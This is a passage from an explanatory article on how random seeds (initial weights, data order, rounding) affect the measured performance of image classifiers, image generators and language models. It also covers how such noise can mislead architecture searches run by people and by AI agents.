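The luck is also partly real when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other sets of images:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
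| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The last three sets, which were designed to differ from ImageNet, show much more real variation. Jordan doesn't know why, but mentions a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In a simple model, they found that the initial weights matter more for inputs unlike any in the training data, because training does less to determine how the model responds to them.

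This kind of luck rarely carries over from one test set to another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was moderately correlated (R² = 0.14) with accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images. For every other pair of test sets, R² was below 0.01. Someone who needs a network for sketches could gain a little by training with several seeds and choosing the network that does best on sketches, but choosing the one that does best on ordinary photographs would hardly help.

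## Does a lucky initialisation stay lucky when the rest of training changes?

In some settings, such as fine-tuning BERT-Large, lucky runs do produce better networks, but the initial weights may not be the cause. The strict lottery-ticket explanation predicts that the same weights will score well again with a new data order, while the instability explanation predicts that they will have no advantage.

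Varying one source of randomness at a time can't distinguish these cases. The table shows accuracies from two imaginary experiments, in which three initialisations are each trained with three data orders.

| Initialisation | Experiment 1, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Experiment 2, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
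| B | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| C | 93.9% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |

In experiment 1, A beats B by 0.2 points and B beats C by 0.2 points whatever the data order. This is a main effect of the initialisation. In experiment 2, every initialisation and every data order averages 94.0%, so the differences come entirely from the interaction between the two. Someone who used only order 1 would see the same gaps in both experiments, and would wrongly conclude from experiment 2 that A is a good initialisation.

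A crossed design avoids this mistake by training every initialisation with every data order. The variance of the scores then splits into four parts:

```
total variance = initialisation + data order + interaction + leftover noise
```

The share h from the earlier sections is the variation due to initialisation alone, divided by the total variation. An experiment that varies only the initialisation, with one fixed data order, measures that variation together with the interaction between initialisation and data order and the leftover noise. Leftover noise is the variation between runs with the same initial weights and the same data order, caused for example by rounding. Separating it from the interaction takes at least two runs of each combination of initial weights and data order.

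Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, argue that ignoring interactions has led researchers to blame the wrong source of randomness. For example, early studies found that language models are very sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, but later ones found that this sensitivity disappears when the examples are better chosen. To measure the effect of one source, Pecher and colleagues vary that source ten times with everything else fixed, repeat this for 20 to 100 settings of everything else, and average the standard deviations. This average doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but it still includes the source's interactions with the others. In experiment 2 above, the method would rate both the initialisation and the data order as important, although neither has an effect of its own.

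### A score for image generators

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, ran a crossed experiment on networks that generate images. Their main score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a large set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception-V3 turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its content. For each set, one then calculates the mean of these lists and their covariance, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With R for the real images and G for the generated ones,

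```
FID = |μ_R - μ_G|² + tr( Σ_R + Σ_G - 2 × (Σ_R × Σ_G)^(1/2) )
```

where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. If there were only one number per image, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For real images with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones with 6 and 1.5, the FID would be 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

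The networks learn by flow matching. At each step, the program mixes the training images with fresh random noise, and the network learns which way to change the mixture to get closer to an image. The noise in the loss is therefore a third source of randomness in training, besides the initial weights and the data order. The trained network generates images from pure noise, so the FID also depends on that starting noise.

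Dufour and colleagues trained 25 networks with different seeds for all three sources, and calculated the FID of each network ten times, using 50,000 new images each time. The FID averaged 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.438 between networks but only 0.137 between repeated evaluations of the same network. Many papers on image generation report an error bar that covers only the variation between evaluations, which gives little indication of how much the FID would change if someone trained the network again.

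### One source at a time

The next experiment varied one source at a time and fixed the other two, with 24 or 25 runs per condition. The last row comes from 24 runs with all three sources fixed, so these runs differed only through rounding on the graphics processors.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of full standard deviation | Share of full variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
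| All three sources | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Noise in the loss | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51% | 25% |
| Rounding only | 0.047 | 11% | 1% |

The initial weights alone reproduce 67% of the standard deviation, or 45% of the variance. The variances of the three sources add up to 129% of the total, which Dufour and colleagues take as a sign that the sources overlap. But a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is typically off by about 14%, so the excess could easily be chance.

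Rounding had almost no effect here, which conflicts with the one-bit experiment, where the smallest possible change to one weight produced almost as much variation in accuracy as new initial weights. If the ten evaluations of each network were independent, the noise in generating images would alone give a standard deviation of about 0.04 between the network averages, so rounding may have added hardly any variation. Even so, the networks' weights typically ended up 5–6% apart, relative to their overall size.

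One possible reason is that accuracy depends on borderline images, whose predicted class changes easily, while FID summarises 50,000 images. That can't be the whole explanation, because new initial weights do change the FID. Small differences also seem to grow less in these generators than in the ResNet. Dufour and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that separately trained generators of this type learn to turn the same noise into nearly the same image. Whatever the reason, a tiny change in these networks isn't equivalent to a new seed, so the strict form of the instability explanation doesn't hold for them.

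The ranking of the 25 generators hardly changed when Dufour and colleagues scored the images with DINOv2 instead of Inception-V3 (Spearman's rho was 0.99), so the luck isn't an accident of the scoring either. In Jordan's split-half test, by contrast, lucky image classifiers lost almost all of their lead on new images. The generators' ranking did change with guidance, a setting that pushes each generated image to look more typical of its class. With the best guidance for each network, the average FID fell to 7.42 and the relative spread halved, but eight of the 25 networks moved at least five places.

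### Ten initialisations and fifteen pairings

In the crossed experiment, Dufour and colleagues combined each of ten initialisations with each of 15 pairings of a data order and a loss-noise seed. Two of the 150 combinations failed to train. Each pairing gives a ranking of the ten initialisations, and the 15 rankings should agree if some initialisations are lucky in themselves.

Kendall's W measures the agreement between any number of rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It adds up the ranks that each item receives and measures how much these totals differ:

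```
W = 12 × S / ( m² × (n³ - n) )
```

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Suppose three pairings rank three initialisations like this:

| Initialisation | Pairing 1 | Pairing 2 | Pairing 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

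The average total is 6, so S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and W is 12 × 8/(9 × 24) = 0.44. Unrelated rankings have an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three rankings but only 0.07 for 15.

In the real experiment W was 0.41, so the rankings agreed much more than chance predicts but far from completely. The initialisation with the best average FID came first in 5 of the 15 pairings, and the one with the worst average came last in 8. Most of the ten initialisations ranked in the top three in some pairings and in the bottom three in others.

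Dufour and colleagues also ranked the 15 pairings separately for each initialisation. These rankings had a W of 0.11 to 0.13, hardly above the 0.10 expected by chance with ten rankings. A pairing that worked well with one initialisation was therefore hardly more likely than any other pairing to work well with a different initialisation.

In these results, the rankings of the initialisations under two different pairings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. The pairings have almost no effect of their own, so this is also a rough estimate of h, the correlation between two runs that share only their initial weights. The standard error is large, about 0.13, because there were only ten initialisations.

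Some initialisations are better than others, though the advantage is small. Dufour and colleagues describe them as "nearly interchangeable" after averaging, with average FIDs from 34.49 to 35.27. That is a range of 0.78, whereas averages over 15 pairings would typically span only about 0.35 if the initialisations had no effect of their own. Someone who trained ten networks and kept the initial weights of the best would see a lead of about 0.67 over the average in that run, and could expect a lead of about 0.24 in a new run with a different pairing.

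### Larger generators

The lottery-ticket explanation also predicts a smaller spread in larger networks. Dufour and colleagues trained four sizes of the same design for two million steps, with 19 to 25 seeds per size.

| Size | Average FID | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
| B | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
| L | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| XL | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

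The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% at every size and every checkpoint from 200,000 steps on, with a median of 1.30%. The standard deviation fell with size, so whether larger generators vary less depends on the measure. A smaller spread would be weak evidence for lottery tickets anyway, as with image classifiers.

The spread is large enough to affect rankings. The two largest sizes differ by only 0.3 on average, so comparing one run of each would put them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. According to Dufour and colleagues, published methods often differ by only 0.1. By the formula given earlier, detecting a gap that small takes about 21 runs of each method at an FID of 15 and a relative spread of 1.3%.

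A lucky seed can also look like a faster method. The luckiest XL network took one million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after two million. Such a seed is hard to pick out early, because rankings of the seeds at 200,000 steps had a Spearman correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final rankings.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning, unequal results after it

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) looked for lucky seeds that can't be identified from the training loss. They trained 278 small language models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as an identification number, so the models had to infer its location from the statements.

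Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In the training questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but the share of mixed questions they answered correctly ranged from 0.07, about what guessing gives (0.06), to 0.50. Choosing the models with the lowest loss would barely have helped, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on mixed questions.

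The differences persisted when the fine-tuning seed changed. Yang and Park picked 43 of the models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining run accounted for 74% of the variance in the results.

One experiment tested whether a model's score came from its initial weights by combining each of ten models' initialisations with the data orders of the other nine, which meant pretraining another 90 models. A model's original score didn't predict how well its initialisation did on average with the other nine data orders (r = -0.12), or how well its data order did with the other nine initialisations (r = 0.02). The best original model's initialisation averaged only 0.15 with other data orders. One new combination reached 0.36, higher than the models that supplied its initial weights (0.30) and its data order (0.25).

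Each combination had only one pretraining run, so the grid can't show how much of the apparent interaction is noise that would remain even with the same initial weights and data order. Ten initialisations are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around -0.12 runs from about -0.70 to 0.55. If the initial weights accounted for all of the variance, the correlation would be close to 1, which the grid rules out. But if they accounted for 36%, as in the image generators, the expected correlation would be about 0.55, at the upper end of the interval.

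Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, which raised the poor models' scores on mixed questions from below 0.10 to about 0.28. Training them to imitate the good model's answers instead had no such effect. In a separate version of the setup, supplying the true coordinates of the cities raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.90, while coordinates assigned to the wrong cities didn't help. So a lucky model seems to be one that ends pretraining with a good internal map, which the initial weights don't determine on their own.

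### Ordinary language models

Yang and Park repeated the imitation experiment with Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning, the worst of ten versions of the 160-million-weight model scored 0.22 on questions that require combining two facts. Its score rose to 0.40 when it imitated a better version's internal activity, and to 0.26 when it imitated its own earlier activity.

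The ten versions come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which collected ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Scores on standard tests were mostly similar across seeds. At the largest size, however, the loss jumped during training with seeds 3 and 4, and their final scores were much lower. Neither problem occurred with these seeds at the four smaller sizes, which is another sign that whether a seed is good or bad depends on the network.

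Each of these seeds changes both the initial weights and the data order, so the main collection can't separate their effects. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses additional versions of the 160-million-weight model in which only one of the two varies. Data order seemed to matter slightly more, but the paper measured how much different kinds of text influenced the model, not how well the model scored. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* combines five initialisations with three data orders, but compares only the range of scores that each source produces. Equal ranges could come from main effects or from an interaction, as in the invented example at the start.

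### Initialisations that did well on several tasks

The best evidence for lucky initial weights comes from Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on four language tasks, pairing every initialisation with every data order. Three tasks had 25 of each, and the fourth had 15 of each. Every run started from the same pretrained weights except in the final layer, whose 2,048 weights (0.0006% of the total) were random.

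All four tasks have two possible answers, so the final layer has the same shape on each and can start from the same random weights. Initialisation 12 ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. If the rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, at least one initialisation would do this well in only about one in 400 experiments. This suggests that some sets of initial weights for the final layer are better than others.

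But the advantage is small compared with the rest of the luck. Dodge and colleagues report the average standard deviation with the initialisation fixed, with the data order fixed, and with both varying. These figures imply roughly the following shares of the variance:

| Task | Initialisation | Data order | Interaction and leftover noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 10% | 6% | 84% |
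| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 0% | 27% | 73% |

On the first three tasks, some runs fail, doing little better than always giving the most common answer. This probably makes the first two columns too high, particularly for CoLA, because an average of standard deviations understates the typical variance when most of the failures come from a few initialisations or data orders. Each combination had only one run, as in Yang and Park's crossed grid, so the last column can't be divided further.

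Dodge and colleagues also found a significant difference between the best and worst initialisations on every task. Their test overstates the significance because they chose the two extremes after seeing the scores. With 25 equally good initialisations, comparing the best with the worst would typically give a p-value of about 0.008. The published value for CoLA is 0.007, so selection alone could explain it. The value for SST, 0.033, is also no lower than one would expect from 15 equally good initialisations. The values for MRPC (0.000002) and RTE (0.0003) are too low for selection alone to explain.

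Choosing the best run can distort comparisons between models too. On MRPC, the best of the 625 runs scored 91.4, higher than the published results of the newer models XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). These are validation scores on only 409 examples, so picking the highest of 625 inflates the 91.4 (the winner's curse).

It is unclear how far these results apply to networks that start entirely from random weights. BERT's final layer is tiny and connects to features that pretraining has already shaped. In a network trained from scratch, the layers that supply those features also start out random, and how they change depends on the data order.

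### Random encoders with new weights

Mundt, Pliushch and Ramesh (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search of Deep Priors*, asked whether their search had merely picked architectures with lucky weights. They searched for encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, but left the encoders' weights random and trained only a linear classifier on top of each one. On CIFAR-10, a random two-layer encoder with a trained linear classifier reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for a fully trained convolutional version of LeNet.

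The search tried 2,500 architectures on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and the best reached about 92% accuracy. Mundt and colleagues then drew new random weights ten times for each of 18 architectures from the search and trained a new classifier each time. Accuracy changed little from draw to draw and the architectures' ranking stayed the same, so they concluded that the results didn't depend on an "initialization lottery".

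The test was easy, however, because it compared six architectures from the bottom of the search, six from around the middle and six from the top. Differences that large would survive a lot of noise, but a lucky draw could still reorder the close competitors at the top. Since the encoders were never trained, the experiment also can't show how initial weights interact with the data order.

When Mundt and colleagues fully trained the same 18 encoders, the best ones improved very little, but the order among the poor and mid-ranked ones changed. So an architecture's rank with random weights can be very stable across draws and still differ from its rank after training.

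### What remains of the lottery-ticket explanation

The estimates of h so far are about 0.28 for Summers and Dinneen's ResNet, 0.36 for the image generators and 0.1 for BERT's final layer on the two tasks with the clearest effect. All are imprecise, but none is close to 1.

The strict form of the lottery-ticket explanation is therefore wrong, at least for the networks in these experiments. In a weaker form that is still possible, some initialisations contain more good subnetworks than others and so do better on average, though not every time. The image generators show this pattern, but an unstable training process that slightly favours some initial weights for any other reason would also produce it. Testing whether the best initialisations contain the best tickets, as suggested earlier, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

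A run's luck may also be settled shortly after training starts, around the point to which Frankle and colleagues reset their larger networks. The combination of initial weights and data order would then matter more than either alone, as Yang and Park found. In their study, luck was settled well before the end of pretraining. They fine-tuned 266 of the models from earlier checkpoints, all with the same loss, and the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. However, the earliest of these checkpoints was about a third of the way through pretraining. And in Summers and Dinneen's ResNet, runs that shared the first tenth of training still varied nearly as much as runs that shared nothing, so what happens that early can't explain much of the luck there.

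A direct test would be to copy a lucky run after 1% of training and continue each copy with a different data order. If the copies kept most of the run's lead, that lead would have to come from the initial weights or the first 1% of training.

### A crossed experiment on architectures

Nobody seems to have crossed initialisations with data orders when training architectures with similar scores, which is the case that matters most for ranking. One could take ten such architectures from a standard search space and train each twice with every combination of 20 initialisations and five data orders. That makes 2,000 runs, far fewer than the 60,000 that Jordan trained for each training length. If h is around 0.3, averaging over the ten architectures would estimate it to within about 0.04.

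Running each combination twice would separate the interaction from leftover noise. If the strict instability explanation is right, two runs with the same initial weights and data order should differ almost as much as two unrelated runs, unless the hardware removes all rounding differences. Scoring every network on each half of the test images separately would show how much of the luck carries over to new images.

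The architectures can all use the same five data orders, though not the same initial weights, so the experiment would also show whether some data orders help every architecture. If some do, using the same data orders for all the architectures in a comparison would make the ranking more precise.

A smaller experiment could test Yang and colleagues' conjecture that architectures win a search through lucky initial weights. When they trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space once each, the ten best probably scored about 0.15 points too high on average. One could train each of these ten another five times from its original weights, with new data orders, and five times from new initial weights. If all of the luck is in the initial weights, the runs from the original weights should score about 0.15 points higher. If h is 0.3, the difference should be about 0.05 points. With a σ of 0.12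 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, so 100 runs could distinguish the two cases.

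## Comparing language-model architectures and searches run by AI agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that take minutes or hours to train. Training a language model can take far more compute, so researchers often train each architecture only once. AI agents now propose and train hundreds or thousands of designs with little supervision, which makes it more likely that the top-ranked design won by luck.

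### Eight runs of one language model

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a common size for academic comparisons. Allen-Zhu trained most of them with a single seed, but trained a standard transformer with eight.

The eight runs differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. They differed by 1 to 3 points on other tests of this kind. They differed more when the model had to write out a fact from a document, by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE.

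If these figures are gaps between the best and worst seed, dividing them by 2.85 gives a rough σ, because the range of eight normal draws averages 2.85σ. The last column shows how many runs of each architecture would reduce the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 5%.

| Benchmark | Largest gap between seeds | Rough σ | Wrong order from single runs, true gap of 2 points | Runs of each for a true gap of 1 point |
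| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA | 9 points | 3.2 | 33% | 54 |
| SWDE | 8 points | 2.8 | 31% | 43 |
| LAMBADA | 4 points | 1.4 | 16% | 11 |
| BoolQ | 3 points | 1.1 | 9% | 6 |

An average over several tests varies less between runs. If luck on different tests is independent, the average of eight such tests has a σ of about 0.3 points, and two runs of each architecture would be nearly enough to detect a true gap of half a point. If some seeds tend to do better on all the tests, the average varies more than this.

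Jordan's independent errors can't explain the swings on FDA. The test has about 1,100 questions, so independent errors would give a σ of at most 1.5 points, about half the estimate in the table. Some of the eight networks were probably better than others at finding facts in documents, and a longer test wouldn't remove that kind of luck.

Allen-Zhu also changed only the initial weights, keeping the data order fixed, and the scores still varied widely. This fits the instability explanation, but because the test used only one data order, it doesn't show whether some initial weights are better than others.

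### Why the loss is steadier

Allen-Zhu's models varied much less between seeds in perplexity on Wikipedia text and in accuracy on HellaSwag, a test where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. The loss of Kim and colleagues' 300-million-weight models also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.008.

Loss varies less between seeds than benchmark accuracy partly because it usually averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, while many benchmarks have only a few thousand questions. (HellaSwag has about 10,000, which may be why it is steadier than the other benchmarks.) The loss also changes gradually. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.49 to the right answer to a two-choice question, and another seed raises this to 0.51. The loss on that question falls from 0.71 to 0.67, but its accuracy jumps from 0 to 1.

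The loss can therefore rank architectures with far fewer runs, but this ranking may not reflect how well they reason. Allen-Zhu argues that ordinary text mixes many skills, so a model can lower its loss by memorising facts and common phrases without getting better at reasoning. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, often has a lower perplexity early in training but does poorly on complex reasoning.

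### Synthetic tasks with larger differences

Allen-Zhu's remedy is to train small models on artificial tasks that each need one skill. The task for reasoning depth, called Depo, gives the model a shuffled list of arrows that form a loop, such as

```
B -> D,  A -> B,  D -> C,  C -> A
```

and asks which item comes a certain number of steps after another. Three steps after A comes C. The model has to answer immediately, without writing out the steps in between. The other four tasks test reasoning about branching dependencies, storing facts, arithmetic with memorised tables, and learning a grammar.

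Architectures perform very differently on these tasks. Transformers reached 8 steps in one version of Depo and 16 in another, while three architectures that replace full attention with a fixed-size memory reached about 4 in both. Allen-Zhu also tested Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. Adding them took one of the fixed-memory architectures from 1 step to 4.

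In ordinary training at 1.3 billion weights, most of these differences were too small to distinguish from noise. A standard transformer scored about the same with Canon layers as without. None of the models could do even two steps of reasoning. Given three people's birth years and statements about who was born in the same year as whom, they chose the right year 30–36% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. If every architecture scores at chance, running more seeds can't show which one reasons better.

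But Allen-Zhu didn't measure seed noise on three of the five synthetic tasks. For these, the paper reports each architecture's best result from one seed and four learning rates. Taking the best of four favours architectures whose results vary more. The differences between 4 and 16 steps are probably too large for this to matter, but smaller differences could be noise.

The synthetic tasks also have to predict how architectures perform on real text. In Allen-Zhu's preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, several of the synthetic findings held. One was the advantage of adding Canon layers to a transformer, which had not been visible at the academic scale.

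### 1,773 designs from ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose architectures, write the code, train the networks and analyse the results. It searched for better forms of linear attention, which gives a model a fixed-size memory so that long texts take less compute. The search had three stages:

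- ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with about 20 million weights each and tested them on 500 questions per benchmark. Of these, 1,350 beat an existing architecture called DeltaNet.
- About 150 of them went on to a version with 340 million weights. Xu and colleagues describe 105 of these as state of the art, and all 105 beat Gated DeltaNet, a stronger baseline.
- Five designs went on to 1.3 billion weights.

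Xu and colleagues don't report the number of seeds, error bars, or training any design twice at the same size. If all 1,773 designs had been equally good, noise would have made the best one look better than it was by about 3.4 standard deviations of the error in a score, an effect called the winner's curse. The small models' average score covers 3,500 questions, so if errors on different questions were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 0.8 points and the overstatement at most 2.8. The highest small-scale score among the 105 designs was 4.1 points above Gated DeltaNet's.

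The larger versions provide a partial check for lucky initialisations, because they start from new weights and a small network's lucky start can't carry over. Xu and colleagues list results at both sizes for the 105 designs. The ten designs with the highest accuracy at the small size beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 1.4 points at the larger size, and the nine with the lowest beat it by 1.3. Accuracy at the small size was therefore almost no help in choosing among these designs.

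The loss carried over better. The ten designs with the lowest loss at the small size had an average loss of 3.425 at the larger size, compared with 3.448 for the ten with the highest. This difference of 0.023 is about a third of the full range among the 105 designs. The list leaves out designs that failed at the larger size, which probably weakens both relationships.

At 340 million weights, the designs beat Gated DeltaNet by 0.27 to 2.48 points, and by 1.35 on average. Judging by Allen-Zhu's swings, a model's average score on these seven tests has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points from run to run, though the noise may differ for smaller models with less training. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The smallest gains could easily be luck, but one unlucky run of Gated DeltaNet could hardly explain an average gain of 1.35.

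It is much less clear which of the 105 is best. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.48 points, so if σ is 0.3, more than a third of the variance would be noise. By the winner's-curse formula, the top design's lead of 2.48 is probably nearly half a point too high. However, Xu and colleagues chose finalists by loss and a language model's assessment of each design as well as by accuracy, and one of the five finalists had a slightly below-average gain at this size.

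In the headline result, from the largest models, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points over 14 tests, "nearly 3×" the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a leading human design. Both gains are measured against the same DeltaNet run. If bad luck lowered that run's score by 0.2 points, the real gains would be 0.77 and 0.14, a ratio of more than five. If good luck raised it by 0.2 points, the ratio would be about two.

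A single noisy test can also have a large effect on these averages. Gated DeltaNet, which is meant to improve on DeltaNet, averaged 0.58 points lower. BoolQ accounts for 0.47 of those points, because Gated DeltaNet scored only 54% on it. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would have scored higher. Differences on this test may depend more on how readily a model answers "yes" than on how well it understands the text.

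The new designs also had more training time than DeltaNet, an advantage that running more seeds wouldn't remove. They trained 18–32% more slowly, but every model trained on the same amount of text. With equal training time, the new designs would have seen less text and their lead would probably have been smaller.

Xu and colleagues repeated the search twice in a shorter version, with 120 results per run. The best overall scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. This suggests that the search makes similar progress each time, but it does not show whether a winning design would keep its lead if retrained.

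### One seed for 63 candidates

A more recent search used far fewer candidates and larger networks. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) formed a research team from 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. Over 80 rounds, the team produced 63 working candidates with about 150 million weights. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to the existing architecture Gated DeltaNet-2.

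Liu and colleagues used seed 3407, the number in the title of Picard's paper, for all the training runs and report no repeats with other seeds. Sharing a seed doesn't remove the effect of luck on the comparison, but they partly accounted for noise by scaling each part of the search score according to how much it had varied in preliminary experiments. They also gave every architecture the same training compute, so slower designs were trained on less text.

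The search overstated the winner's ability to find facts in long texts because its test was easier than the full evaluation, not because of the seed. The search test supplied the first token of the answer and checked whether the model could predict the rest. The winner raised accuracy from 28.9% to 50.0% on this test, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% in the full evaluation of the same networks. On the simplest task with 4,000 tokens of text, it scored 98% on the search test and 1% in the full evaluation. More training seeds might have confirmed the winner's advantage on the search test without revealing this problem.

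Liu and colleagues then trained the winner and three existing architectures at 1.3 billion weights. On six tests of finding facts in real documents, the winner averaged 33.4% and Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 32.5%. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, FDA, where the winner was 5.1 points ahead. Allen-Zhu's scores on the same test differed by up to 9 points between seeds. By those figures, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the six-test average, so seed variation alone could easily produce a lead of 0.9 points.

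The winner's lead of 1.9 points on eight reasoning tests is harder to explain by luck. BoolQ accounts for 0.8 points of the lead, but the remaining 1.1 is more than twice the standard deviation that Allen-Zhu's swings imply.

The team also tried a search that scored candidates only by perplexity. It found an architecture with a much lower perplexity on LAMBADA (46.4, against 52.3 for Context-First DeltaNet), but it did worse on reasoning, retrieval and Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues see this as a warning for systems such as Karpathy's autoresearch, which scores changes to a language model by a form of its loss. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on one search per objective and one run of each winner. Still, it illustrates how scoring by loss makes seed noise less of a problem but may lead a search to neglect abilities that have little effect on the average loss per token.

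Their comparisons between ways of organising the team have the same weakness. The full system's best search score was 1.04, compared with 0.54 when the researchers had no special backgrounds and 0.76 when they took turns in a fixed order, but each figure comes from a single search. In Woehrle and colleagues' experiments, repeated searches with identical settings varied enough to produce large gaps like these by chance.

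### Keeping or discarding each change

Luck can also accumulate when an agent improves one architecture step by step. In Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, an agent ran about 100 experiments on an image classifier over ten weeks. It made one change at a time, tested each change in a single experiment, and kept it only if the result beat the current champion.

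If none of 100 changes had any real effect, the rule would still accept about four of them, because about that many would set new records by chance. About two of these would come in the first ten experiments. The champion's recorded score would rise by 2.5σ on average.

This would look like rapid early progress followed by a plateau, which is roughly what Safdar and Saadeldin observed before the agent's progress picked up again. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, since the classifier went from weak to strong and one early change produced about 80% of the gain on CIFAR-10. But a champion with a lucky score could have made the plateau longer. If σ is 0.2 points and the champion's score is 0.3 points too high, a change that truly adds 0.2 points has a 31% chance of beating it, compared with 84% if the champion's score were accurate.

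Safdar and Saadeldin explain the plateau differently. They say the keep-or-discard rule pushes the agent towards small, safe changes, and that progress resumed after the agent gained access to research papers and permission to make larger changes to the code. Both explanations could be true, and rerunning each new champion with a few fresh seeds would help to tell them apart.

### Confirming the winner with fresh seeds

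Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this kind of check into an agent's work. Their agent designs small networks that steer a spacecraft, choosing the width, depth and training settings. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a fixed baseline with several seeds (ten in the reported results) to measure its average score and σ.
2. Let the agent search quickly, with one run per design.
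3. Retrain the top few designs with seeds that the search didn't use.
4. Accept a design only if its new average beats the baseline's by at least 2σ and every run meets the safety rules.
5. Undo the agent's changes one at a time to see which of them matter, then test the simplified design again with fresh seeds.

Jain and Linares retested designs with new seeds on two problems, and the winner changed both times. In the second problem, a spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores were better. The agent's best single run scored 0.33, with a network 128 neurons wide. Over ten new seeds, that design averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A network 256 neurons wide replaced it as the winner, averaging 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Both designs were far better than the baseline, which had averaged 8.45.

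A threshold of 2σ is strict when each average comes from ten runs. If the noise is equal, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.45σ, so a design that is really 1σ better would pass about 1% of the time. This strictness hardly matters when the gains are as large as these, but in a search among good language-model architectures, where many real gains are smaller than σ, the threshold would reject most of the improvements.

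The procedure also uses the baseline's σ for every design, although noise can differ greatly between designs. In the first problem, which had no forbidden zone, the baseline missed its target by 4.04 metres on average, with a σ of 0.26. The winner missed by 0.101 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Four of the agent's changes seemed not to matter when Jain and Linares undid them one at a time, but undoing all four together increased the miss to 0.192 metres. The increase is about a third of the baseline's σ but 13 times the winner's own standard deviation. Measuring σ again for the finalists would make the last step more sensitive.

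Jain and Linares ran the agent only once on each problem, so the check shows that the final design is good, but not how often the agent would find a good one.

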